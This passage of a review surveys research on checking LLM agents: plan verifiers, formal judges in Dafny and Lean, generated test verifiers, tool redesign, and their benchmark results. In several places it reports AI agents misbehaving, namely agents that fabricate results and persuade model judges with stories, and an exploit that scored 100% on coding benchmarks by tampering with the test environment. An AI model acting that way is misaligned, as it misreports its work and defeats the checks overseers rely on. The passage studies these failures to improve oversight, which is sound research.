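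The planner-only system is also at a disadvantage because it lacks the structured, named outputs that VERIMAP passes between steps. On GSM8K, the system with the reviewer scored 82.0% in a single pass, before the reviewer's verdicts could have any effect, which was already 25 points above the planner-only system.

The weaker executor complicates the comparison with ReAct too. GPT-4.1 does all the work in the ReAct baseline but only plans in VERIMAP. A win for VERIMAP is more impressive for that reason, and a loss is harder to interpret. With other models as planners (and as the ReAct agent), there were some large losses:

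| Planner or ReAct model | System | BigCodeBench-Hard | Olympiads | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ReAct | 39.19% | 58.6% | 31.8% |
| o3 | Planner with model reviewer | 28.38% | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| o3 | VERIMAP | 40.54% | 68.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 27.84% | 34.2% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Planner with model reviewer | 22.22% | 38.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | VERIMAP | 32.39% | 47.7% | 64.6% |

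Claude Sonnet 4 alone beat VERIMAP by almost 20 points on MultiHopRAG. ReAct also beat both planners by six to eight points on HumanEval. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already very good at a task, writing a good plan for it may be harder than doing it.

The weak executor can't fully explain VERIMAP's losses on MultiHopRAG, because the system with the generic reviewer used the same executor and scored 10 points higher with o3 and 14 points higher with Claude. In programming and mathematics, VERIMAP beat the generic reviewer with all three planners. So the planner's tests did well where code could compute something about the answer, and unevenly where a model had to judge it. This pattern is suggestive but not a clean comparison, because the subject changes along with the type of test.

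### Models that write formal checks

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing code with judgement, because the same model can be used in both roles. Its system reviews runs after they finish. A model breaks the user's request into small questions of fact, which the software answers by parsing the record where it can and asking a model where it can't. The model then writes the requirements in Dafny, a language for verifiable programs, and the Z3 solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

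In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, which a model judge could easily overlook.

The user asked for check-in on the same day as arrival, but the formal rule in this example only requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival. A hotel booking that started three days after the flight landed would therefore pass. As with the 24-hour rule, the formula is weaker than the sentence it came from.

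Zhou and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe behaviour, VitaBench covers constraints on things like food orders and travel, and Deceivers covers agents that fabricate results. The figures are averages over runs from seven agent models:

| Judge | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
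| Model with a tidied, structured record | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| Model that writes and runs Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

Python checks were only one to three points better than a tidy record, so code by itself added little. FormalJudge did considerably better. Its careful breakdown into small questions, each with only the relevant part of the record, is a more likely cause than the mathematical guarantees that Zhou and colleagues credit. They argue that a Python script covers only specific cases and may itself contain bugs. But once the system has filled in the facts about one trip, comparing two dates gives the same result in Python as in Dafny. A fair Python baseline would also need the same breakdown into small questions.

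The accuracy figures also depend on model judgement. The reference label for each run is a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, one of which is also the main judge. If all three make the same mistake, a formal check that correctly disagrees with them is scored as wrong.

The best argument for the approach is that it is harder to deceive. The solver checks recorded actions and results and ignores the agent's explanations, so a persuasive story has less influence on the verdict. In tests with the Qwen2.5 family, the accuracy of model judges fell from 78–85% on agents with 7 billion parameters to 62–71% on agents with 72 billion. FormalJudge stayed above 90% throughout, even with the smallest model as judge. Its remaining errors came mainly from breaking up the request incorrectly or misreading the record, two steps that still depend on a model.

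### What makes a generated check reliable

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how models write checks by asking coding agents to write a verifier for a task before anyone had attempted it. The agents saw the task and its starting state but no solutions. The researchers then ran each verifier on correct and incorrect attempts and compared its verdicts with the benchmark's official ones.

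They score agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A verifier that passes everything scores 0, and one that agrees perfectly scores 1. A missing verdict counts as wrong.

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent, OpenCode. A list states what evidence the verifier will have, with the rule that the database overrides anything the agent merely claims in conversation. A searchable library holds 19,603 rules that task descriptions tend to leave out. And nine short principles explain how to write a fair test, for example by checking outcomes and not the method. On 58 τ²-bench tasks, with the model GLM-5.2 throughout, removing one part at a time gave these results:

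| Version | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence list | 0.726 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 |
| Without the writing principles | 0.250 |
| Plain OpenCode, with none of the three | 0.563 |

Without the principles, the evidence list and the rules did harm, because the agent used the extra information to write more assertions, which rejected more correct work. This was generally the main fault of generated verifiers. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

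Two cases show what the evidence list and the library are for. In one customer-service task, plain OpenCode's verifier accepted a run with no identity check in the database because the conversation contained a date of birth. In another, Claude Code's verifier rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the three additions, the verifier found a rule linking the baggage allowance to membership and accepted the booking.

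Zhang and colleagues developed their method on the same τ²-bench tasks, so the 0.787 is probably too high. On two benchmarks they added later, Veritas led the best ordinary coding agent by 0.07 to 0.08. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's Codex CLI did better than Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks they could report. They didn't compare generated verifiers with a model that reads each τ²-bench run and gives a verdict.

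Official tests, which people usually write, tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues note that even after 93 developers had screened a well-known set of software tasks, the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in the cleaned version still accepted wrong patches. One exploit scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. A coded check therefore needs both a good specification and protection from tampering by the agent.

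### When the check is exact

Mathematics has the cleanest check, and teams of agents used it on a large scale in autumn 2026. Lean, the language of Sankar and colleagues' policy checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean proving the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. Anthropic had already announced an 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by a similar team, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents reproducing it with general tools and a shared database. The controller still mattered. Anthropic's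 early attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project's state, and the effort succeeded only after they began working from a shared graph of theorem statements. Lean also doesn't check that a theorem states what people meant, so Anthropic separately confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

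## What changes when a plan is checked before it is executed?

An agent that writes out a plan gives a reviewer something to read before any tool runs. VERIMAP's tests come later, once a step has produced its output, and by then the step may have charged a card or deleted a file. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measured what an earlier check is worth. They compared four agents, each with one more part than the last:

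1. **No plan:** ordinary ReAct.
2. **Optional plan:** the model writes a plan first, but nothing makes the agent follow it.
3. **Steering plan:** the executor gets the plan as an explicit guide to what it should do.
4. **Checked plan:** a verifier reviews the steering plan before the executor starts. Rezaeian and colleagues call this design Dual-Loop.

### The verifier and the scorer

Dual-Loop's planner gets the user's goal, the tools' schemas and a short summary of the starting state. It writes the steps with their arguments and notes where each value comes from. The verifier then looks for five kinds of fault:

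- an unknown tool, or arguments that break its schema
- a value that no earlier step supplies
- information the agent should have asked for or looked up first
- an unmet precondition
- a change that conflicts with the state earlier steps leave behind

If the verifier finds a fault, it points to the earliest bad step and the planner tries again. On the first two benchmarks below, the planner got up to five attempts. If none passed, the executor went ahead without an approved plan.

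This verifier is a language model. It has schemas and preconditions, but like any model reviewer it can misjudge them and approve a plan that won't run. The executor can also depart from a plan that would have run.

Symbolic checking is used only for scoring, after the agent has run. A deterministic program replays the calls the agent made against the benchmark's tools and state, and stops at the first call that fails. The experiment therefore tests whether a model's review of a plan leads to calls that pass this check. It can't show how well a symbolic plan checker would work.

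The verifier's five questions also match the five causes the scorer uses to label failures. Executability is the measure on which Dual-Loop should look best.

### From valid calls to task success

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a contact. The agent passes the contact's phone number instead of the stored ID the tool requires, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches by phone number, gets the ID and deletes the contact. The task succeeds, but the first of the three calls was invalid.

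Rezaeian and colleagues define the first-error depth as the position of the first invalid call, which is 1 here. If all T calls in a run are valid, the depth is T + 1 by convention, and the run counts as fully executable. A later repair doesn't change the classification.

Three rates describe a set of runs:

- q is the share of runs that are fully executable.
- s is the success rate among those runs.
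- r, the recovery rate, is the success rate among runs with at least one invalid call.

Every run is in one group or the other. Runs that are fully executable and successful make up a share qs of the total, and runs that recover make up (1 − q)r, so

$$\text{task success} = qs + (1-q)r$$

Llama-4 Maverick with a steering plan shows how far task success and executability can come apart. On 200 tasks from the multi-turn part of BFCL, only 10 runs were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 recovered. That gives

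$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.726 \approx 0.74$$

Of the 148 successful runs, 138 (93%) contained an invalid call. A reader who saw only the final score would infer a big improvement over ReAct, which succeeded on 27% of the same tasks with the same model.

Under the formula, a check that turns runs with an invalid call into clean runs, and changes nothing else, raises the expected number of successes by s − r for each run it converts. Even a check that works perfectly could therefore lower task success if r is larger than s.

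### BFCL: success from the plan, clean execution from the check

The BFCL sample had 50 tasks from each of four categories: ordinary, missing function, missing information, and long context. The results are for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The values of s follow from the other figures.

| Agent | Fully executable (q) | Success when executable (s) | Recovery (r) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
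| No plan | 69% | about 88% | 0% | 61% |
| Optional plan | 78% | nearly 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Steering plan | 47% | nearly 100% | 88% | 94% |
| Checked plan | 94% | nearly 100% | 0% | 94% |

Checking the plan before execution doubled the share of fully executable runs from 47% to 94% but did not improve task success. An optional plan had already raised task success by 17 points. Using the plan to steer execution raised it by another 16, but cut the share of fully executable runs from 78% to 47%.

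The steering plan's first call was invalid in 23% of runs, compared with 5% for ReAct and about 2% with the checked plan. No tool had returned anything by then, so new results can't have made these plans outdated. They were wrong when written, perhaps because a planner that writes every step before looking anything up has to guess some values.

ReAct recovered in none of its 61 runs with an invalid call, while the agent with the steering plan recovered in about 93 of 106. Rezaeian and colleagues don't explain this surprising difference. They labelled the cause of each first failure but don't report how many failures had each cause, so readers can't tell whether the two agents made different mistakes.

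A plan may keep an agent from getting stuck. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step agents with agents that write a full plan and revise it when a call fails. In their hardest search setting, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with identical arguments in 67% of runs when it worked step by step and in 14% when it planned ahead. They conjecture that having to rewrite the rest of the plan makes the model reconsider its strategy. The steering plan in Rezaeian and colleagues' agents stays fixed, but it still shows the executor the remaining steps.

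Some of the plan's gain in task success may come from the flaw that Liu and Han found in BFCL's scoring, which can favour agents that don't ask for what is missing. Half of the sampled tasks have something missing, so an agent that follows its plan without asking could benefit.

### Other models, and ToolSandbox

Rezaeian and colleagues ran the same four agents on 200 ToolSandbox tasks, and repeated both tests with GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 Maverick. Each cell gives the share of fully executable runs, then task success:

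| Agent | BFCL, GPT-4.1 | BFCL, Llama-4 | ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | ToolSandbox, GPT-4.1 | ToolSandbox, Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 62%, 52% | 37%, 27% | 74%, 59% | 72%, 49% | 50%, 38% |
| Optional plan | 79%, 77% | 60%, 56% | 82%, 61% | 81%, 56% | 64%, 49% |
| Steering plan | 35%, 93% | 5%, 74% | 48%, 69% | 36%, 62% | 9%, about 55% |
| Checked plan | 96%, 96% | 88%, 79% | 94%, 63% | 96%, 62% | 80%, 61% |

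In every column, clean runs were much rarer with an unchecked steering plan than with no plan, but adding the check made them more common than with no plan. The check had a small and inconsistent effect on task success, ranging from a gain of about 6 points with Llama-4 to a loss of 6 points with GPT-5.4, both on ToolSandbox.

The formula helps explain that loss. With the steering plan, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 73% of runs with an invalid call and only about 65% of runs without one. The check moved most runs into the group without invalid calls, where the success rate stayed at about two-thirds, so avoiding the error apparently didn't help on these tasks. However, the drop is only about 12 tasks out of 200 and the confidence intervals overlap (62–76% and 56–69%), so it could also be due to chance.

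Rezaeian and colleagues did not test constrained decoding. It would have prevented some of the invalid calls without a verifier, but not calls like the one with the mistaken phone number in the contact example.

### τ³-bench: no clear advantage

The third test used all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ³-bench's base sets, with one attempt per task. The cells again show fully executable runs, then task success:

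| Agent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 95%, 43% | 84%, 46% | 52%, 18% |
| Optional plan | 94%, 46% | 82%, 51% | 55%, 18% |
| Steering plan | 93%, 51% | 79%, 49% | 60%, 18% |
| Checked plan | 93%, 46% | 81%, 45% | 51%, 14% |

With all three models, the checked plan had the lowest task success or was within three points of the lowest, and it never had the most clean runs. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The table shows none of the large gains in executability seen on the other two benchmarks.

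A separate test compared verifiers more carefully. GPT-5.4 served as planner and executor throughout, and every version of the agent began each task with the same initial plan. The table shows the change from an agent with an unchecked steering plan:

| Verifier | Fully executable | Task success | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the executor is told the plan was accepted | 0.0 points | −7.3 points | −8,400 | −3 s |
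| GPT-5.4, one plan at most | −0.6 | −1.2 | +700 | +43 s |
| GPT-4.1, up to five plans | 0.0 | −8.5 | +7,100 | +31 s |
| GPT-5.4, up to five plans | +0.6 | 0.0 | +40,700 | +177 s |

Every 95% interval for the change in executability includes zero. The most favourable one, for GPT-5.4 with up to five plans, runs from −1.8 to +3.0 points, so a gain near the 47 points on BFCL is very unlikely here. That setting also added by far the most tokens and model time. In the main comparison, the steering plan without a check used about 95,000 tokens and 68 seconds of model time per task, so another 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds is a large increase for no measurable benefit.

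Checking added much less overhead in the main comparison, about 3,000 tokens and 15 seconds with GPT-5.4. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the verifier in that comparison had a smaller budget or rejected fewer plans.

In the first row of the verifier table, no one reviewed the plan but the executor was told it had passed, and task success fell by 7.3 points. It fell by a similar amount when the weaker GPT-4.1 reviewed the plan. The intervals for both drops only just exclude zero, so neither is firm. If the drops are real, an executor may be less likely to depart from a flawed plan once it is told the plan was approved.

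### Do plans go stale in conversation?

Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that BFCL mostly tests sequences of calls fixed in advance, whereas in τ³-bench the customer's replies and changes in the database can make an approved plan out of date. They present this as a hypothesis to test.

A plan that passes a check can still go out of date during execution. An airline customer who hears the change fee may decide to keep the original flight, and no verifier could have known that beforehand. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* provides some indirect evidence that planning everything first suits settings where the facts don't change. On questions about databases and Wikipedia, planning everything first and replanning after a failed call was about as accurate as planning step by step, and used a third to a half of the tokens. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep its advantage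 in more changeable settings. Replanning only after a failed call wouldn't help the airline customer, because a plan can go out of date without any call failing.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports similar evidence from web browsing, where agents completed more of their subgoals with plans they had revised after exploring a site than with their initial plans.

But staleness doesn't explain all of the results. ToolSandbox also has a simulated user who talks to the agent, and the check greatly improved executability there. For GPT-5.4 on τ³-bench, a simpler explanation is that the check had almost nothing to fix, since only 12 of the 164 runs with a steering plan contained an invalid call. But Llama-4 made many invalid calls, and the check didn't reduce them either.

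*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides another reason for doubt. Its agent writes a new plan after each customer reply, so no plan is more than one message old. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks the plan against formal versions of the tools' contracts and the airline's policy. On the 50 τ² airline tasks, adding this check raised the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. Violations fell only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash.

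Even fresh plans and a formal verifier produced little improvement, partly because many plans never passed verification. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, only 38 of 60 plans passed within eight retries when the planner had to write each one from scratch, compared with 65 of 68 when it could assemble them from ready-made, verified procedures.

The other reason is that the executor, a language model, can depart from the plan. With the ready-made procedures but no check on individual calls, the agents still committed 12 and 22 violations. When He and colleagues added a monitor that tests each call just before it runs, success rose from 50% to 60% and from 38% to 62%, and violations necessarily fell to zero. On these tasks, checking the calls mattered much more than checking the plan.

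The low absolute scores on τ³-bench are another reason for caution. Barres and colleagues report about 85% for text agents with reasoning, though possibly on a different mix of tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored between 43% and 51% in Rezaeian and colleagues' setup. Something in that setup may have held the agents back, and a check might help a better-performing agent by a different amount.

### When a repaired call matters

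With GPT-5.4 on BFCL, the check did not change task success, so its value there depends entirely on how much harm an invalid call does. In the contact example, the invalid call did almost no harm, because the tool rejected it, the contact list stayed the same, and the agent lost one round.

An invalid call can be a sensible way to find something out. Lu and colleagues write that some dependencies in ToolSandbox "can only be discovered through trial and error". In their example of a successful run, the agent tries to send a message, gets a connection error, turns on cellular service and tries again. That run meets every milestone, but Rezaeian and colleagues' scorer would not count it as fully executable. An agent could avoid the error by checking the phone's settings before each message, but this would add an unnecessary call whenever the service was already on.

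Failed calls that the agent later repairs matter more when the attempt itself has consequences. A service may charge for each request, or lock an account after three wrong codes. A badly written tool may complete half of a change before it returns an error. In other workflows, a failed call brings in a member of staff, who has to be paid even if the agent would have recovered alone. The agent may also fail to recover, as Llama-4 did in 52 of its 190 BFCL runs with an invalid call.

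*Before the Fall* describes a way to directly measure the harm done by the steps leading up to a chosen point in a run. The method replays the run from that point and compares the chance of failure from there with the chance of failure from the start. If the two are equal, the steps in between did no harm.

A rejected call can also be a sign that the agent is guessing. In the contact example, the agent passed a guess as the contact ID, and the tool rejected the call only because no contact had that ID. If one had, the tool would have deleted the wrong contact. Many rejected guesses therefore suggest that some others went through.

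Wrong calls that go through are usually the more serious problem, and checking whether a call can execute doesn't detect them. With GPT-5.4 and a steering plan on τ³-bench, nearly half of the runs in which every call was valid still failed the task. Even among runs that τ-bench had scored as successful, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found procedural violations in 27% to 78%, depending on the model.

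In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined which calls decide the outcome in τ-bench. They counted how many more or fewer calls an agent made than a successful reference run. Each extra or missing call that changes the database cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. Part of this difference comes from how τ-bench scores runs, since one extra cancellation will almost always leave the wrong final database. Only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps changed anything, so a developer who can check only some calls could start with those.

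## How much of the gain comes from extra computation, better tools or a stronger model?

Developers who add a checker usually change other things too. The new system usually makes more model calls, because a rejected tool call leads to another attempt. Its tools often have stricter arguments and more helpful error messages. Sometimes a better model does part of the work. Any of these changes could raise a benchmark score on its own.

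A comparison can rule out extra computation as the source of the gain by giving the system without the checker the same number of attempts or tokens as the system with it. It can rule out clearer tools by giving both systems the same tools and instructions, so that they differ only in whether the checker can reject anything. It can rule out a stronger model by using the same model for every role in both systems.

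### Extra attempts and tokens

Suppose an agent solves a task on half of its attempts, independently each time. With four attempts and a perfect check, it delivers a correct answer with probability $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$. The probability stays at 50% if the agent makes four attempts but can't tell good answers from bad, or if it has a perfect check but makes only one attempt. The 44-point gain requires both the extra attempts and the check, so it can't be credited to either alone.

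A fair baseline would make the best use of the extra attempts without a checker, for example by taking a majority vote. Stechly and colleagues tested majority voting in their puzzle experiments, and it helped far less than a coded checker with the same limit of 15 attempts.

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has no such baseline. Its system, HEART, has a planner, a router that fills in arguments, and a model-driven wrapper around each tool that turns a plain-language request into a call. A model reviewer judges each result. If a result fails, the planner uses the reviewer's feedback to write a new plan, up to three times. Every role runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so a stronger model can't explain the results.

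The table shows two of the benchmarks. On NESTFUL, the output of one call becomes the input of the next, and the table gives the share of call sequences that match the reference exactly.

| Version | ToolBench pass rate | NESTFUL, exact sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to three new plans | 75.1% | 44% |
| Up to two new plans | 65.9% | 42% |
| One new plan | 51.4% | 27% |
| No new plans | 47.6% | 15% |
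| No reviewer | 47.6% | 15% |
| No planner | 57.2% | 26% |
| No router | 62.4% | 28% |
| No tool library or wrappers | 16.1% | 6% |

The rows for "no new plans" and "no reviewer" are identical because the planner retries only in response to the reviewer's verdict, and the verdict has no other effect. The 27.5-point gain on ToolBench therefore comes from the reviewer and the retries together. To separate their effects, Jin and colleagues could have had the planner write several plans without feedback and taken a vote on the answers.

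In the other rows, removing the planner, the router, the tool layer and the reviewer one at a time lowers the score by 17.9, 12.7, 59.0 and 27.5 points. Each drop shows how much worse the rest of the system works without that part. The drops can't be shares of the gain, because they add up to 117 points, more than the whole system's score.

HEART also used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, for instance 24,531 against 8,126 per airline task. It solved 72% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 64%. HEART still cost much less because its small model's tokens were cheap, so it may be better value. But GPT-5.4 might have closed the eight-point gap if it had also used three times as many tokens.

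#### What the rejection message adds

A rejection can give the model information as well as another attempt. Lin and colleagues tested a validator in a ReAct loop but didn't separate these two effects. Sankar and colleagues separated them by comparing a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

Adding an explanation to the denial reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across all five models. With a bare denial, Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 different actions. The explanation also raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% to 9.1%. The two-point difference in task success could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

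The same researchers also tried repairing calls without a model. After the runs ended, a search program in Lean went through 252 denials caused by a wrong argument value. For 88 of them, it found a similar call and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these repairs changed the refund destination to the original payment method. The agents never received the repaired calls, so their effect on task success is unknown. If they did improve it, extra model computation could hardly be the reason.

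### Clearer tools and instructions

Instructions can raise an agent's score by giving away test items. The Princeton leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included items from the test.

In ordinary cases, better tools prevent some of the violations that a checker would otherwise get credit for preventing. Hong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on medical records with two sets of tools and no checks. The original set had generic tools for sending web requests, while the replacement had eight tools, each for one kind of record or order. Changing the tools reduced the share of runs with a violation from 39% to 23%, though task success also fell, from 64% to 59%. On tasks where the user tried to manipulate the agent, the share of runs with a violation fell from 78% to 62%.

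In the comparison of agents with and without checks, the tools also differ slightly. Six of the 16 airline tools require an extra argument in the checked version, such as the customer's ID for a cancellation. An agent that has to supply the ID may look up the customer more carefully, even if the check never rejects a call.

#### Thinker

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, provide the best evidence of how much tools can matter. (Yunnan Wu, the first author, is not the Wu who led the AutoGen paper.) Their system, Thinker, handles the retail tasks in τ-bench. The controller is still a ReAct-style loop. Most of the changes are in the tools:

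- **State machines.** Each business process, such as changing an order, is a small program with a fixed set of states. The model's first call is only a dry run, in which the program checks the arguments and whether the shop allows the change. It then returns a confirmation message for the customer, and makes the change only after the model reports an explicit yes. The system can also hide all other tools until the model has authenticated the customer.
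- **Tools with a model inside.** If a customer wants the most expensive shoes in size 9, the main model passes on the request in words. Another model call turns it into a database-style filter, and code applies the filter.
- **A tidier context.** The system removes tool results that the agent no longer needs, and adds the product's name wherever the customer mentions only its ID.

Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The figures are average success rates over five runs.

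| Change | Llama-3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| Several tool calls at once | 50.6% | 71.7% |
| Tools with a model inside | 60.9% | 71.8% |
| Better lookup tools | 62.3% | 71.7% |
| State machines | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| Tidier context and prompt changes | 81.9% | 82.6% |

GPT-4o was almost 19 points ahead of Llama at the start, but the two models were within a point of each other with all the changes. The smaller Llama-3.1 70B reached 71.3% with the full system, slightly above GPT-4o's baseline. On these tasks, redesigning the tools improved scores about as much as switching to a much better model.

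The state machines gave the largest gain with both models, 15.6 and 8.6 points. But this step combines a coded check of the shop's rules, a compulsory confirmation, hidden tools, and instructions written for the current stage of the conversation. The first two are forms of symbolic checking. A version with the same instructions that never rejected a call would show how much the rejections contribute, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

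The gain attributed to each component also depends on the order of the table's rows. If the state machines had been added first, they might have fixed some of the errors that the tools with a model inside fixed. Those tools added 10.3 points for Llama and 0.1 for GPT-4o, perhaps because Llama, the weaker model, had more trouble picking products from a long list.

Thinker doesn't completely rule out extra computation or a stronger model as explanations for the gain. Its helper tools make extra model calls, and the paper gives no token counts. When GPT-4o ran the main loop, the helper tools still ran on Llama, so that version used two models.

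The scores also can't be compared directly with other τ-bench results, because the researchers corrected 18 of the tasks and wrote a better prompt for the simulated customer. They made these changes for the baselines as well as for Thinker. The simulated customer still caused many of the remaining failures. For example, one was supposed to ask to pay with a gift card but never mentioned it.

#### OpenTools

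Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, changed the toolbox while keeping the controller and model fixed. They compared a 13-tool collection from an earlier system, OctoTools, with OpenTools, their own collection of 42. The controllers were ReAct, the OctoTools planner–executor system, and a team with a planner and a verifier. Each cell gives average accuracy over 15 benchmarks, with the old toolbox and then the new one:

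| Controller | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, direct answer | 42.2% | 73.5% |
| ReAct | 49.3% → 58.2% | 74.2% → 78.1% |
| OctoTools | 45.8% → 56.0% | 71.1% → 75.8% |
| Team with verifier | Not tested | 71.7% → 75.2% |

The new toolbox added 9 to 10 points with the weaker model and 3 to 5 with the stronger one. Changing the model added 20 to 25 points. Changing the controller mattered least. ReAct, the simplest of the three controllers, led by 2 to 3 points in every column. The main exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, where the team scored 66.1% with the new toolbox and ReAct scored 55.9%.

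Dang and colleagues attribute the gains to "intrinsic tool accuracy", meaning whether a tool returns the right result when the agent uses it correctly. Their experiment can't show that, because the new toolbox also does things the old one couldn't, such as solving mazes with specialised tools. ReAct's biggest gain with GPT-4o-mini was on a set of visual puzzles, from 39.7% to 77.1%, while the same agent gained less than four points on graduate-level science questions. A test of tool accuracy would keep the same 13 functions and fix their faults.

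### A stronger model

The simplest way to compare a checker with a better model is to vary both, as Hong and colleagues did on the τ² airline tasks. Without checks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 gained 32 points. Adding checks gained 12 points for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5. GPT-4o with checks still solved far fewer tasks than GPT-5 without them.

GPT-4o with checks, however, broke no enforceable rules, while GPT-5 without checks broke one in a fifth of its runs. The researchers couldn't classify another 10% of the GPT-5 runs.

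When the checker is itself a model, the gain could come from bringing in a better model. *RubricRefine* (2026) includes a small test of this. In its method, a model writes a scoring guide for a task, grades a draft against it, and repairs the draft before any tool runs. With the same prompts and budgets, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 85.2% of tasks when it did its own grading and 86.1% when the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading. The gain didn't depend on the newer model, but the test covers only one pair of models, with three runs for the setup where Claude graded.

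Agents that run on the same model can still differ in other ways that affect their results. In Zhang and colleagues' study of generated verifiers, ordinary coding agents all used the same model, but their verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts (κ) on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Adding the three parts of Veritas to Claude Code raised its agreement on Terminal-Bench from 0.24 to 0.59 but slightly lowered it on τ²-bench.

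#### MAVEN

Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAVEN* that structure around a model can make up for some of its weakness. MAVEN has the model extract the relevant facts, set itself one small task, make a tool call, and store the result along with its verification. If the verification fails, the model revises the task or the call. On MAVEN-Bench, a set of 100 mathematics and physics problems from the same researchers, MAVEN raised accuracy from 48% to 71% for the open model GPT-OSS-120b, from 32% to 66% for GPT-5, and from 6% to 54% for Llama-4 Maverick.

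Surprisingly, GPT-5 alone scored lower than GPT-OSS-120b alone, and the rules are a likely reason. An agent may make only one tool call per reply and must do all its calculations through tools, and a run that breaks these rules can't count as a clean success. GPT-4.1 grades each run out of 100, with 70 points for tool use, 20 for correctness and 10 for the approach. With GPT-OSS-120b, MAVEN raised the tool-use score from 62.6 to 67.4 but the correctness score only from 17.5 to 18.2. Much of the gain may therefore come from following the rules, which suit MAVEN's one-step routine.

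The paper doesn't ablate MAVEN's parts, so the verification could account for most of the gain or very little of it. It gives no token counts, but it lists a cost of $1.5 for MAVEN and $0.9 for the base model, which suggests that MAVEN uses more computation. Two of the four authors work for a company, CoreThink AI, so an independent replication would be useful.

MAVEN's record on established benchmarks is mixed. Ghugarkar and colleagues ran MAVEN themselves but took most of the other models' scores from earlier reports, and they left out the base model. Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2*, a page that collects published results, has scores for it and for Qwen3.5-122B, a newer open model of about the same size. These are the results on τ²-bench:

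| Domain | GPT-OSS-120b | GPT-OSS-120b with MAVEN | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 49.2% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Retail | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 62.6% |
| Telecom | 66.0% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

The scores come from different test setups, so a gap of a few points means little. In the telecom domain, however, GPT-5 and the newer open model were about 30 points ahead, which is too much for the different setups to explain. MAVEN added less than a point there, but it may have added 9 to 13 points in the airline and retail domains.

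Some of the scores taken from other sources are doubtful, because MAVEN's comparison table lists exactly the same airline and retail figures for τ-bench as for τ²-bench for six of the seven other models.

### If models keep improving, do they still need checkers?

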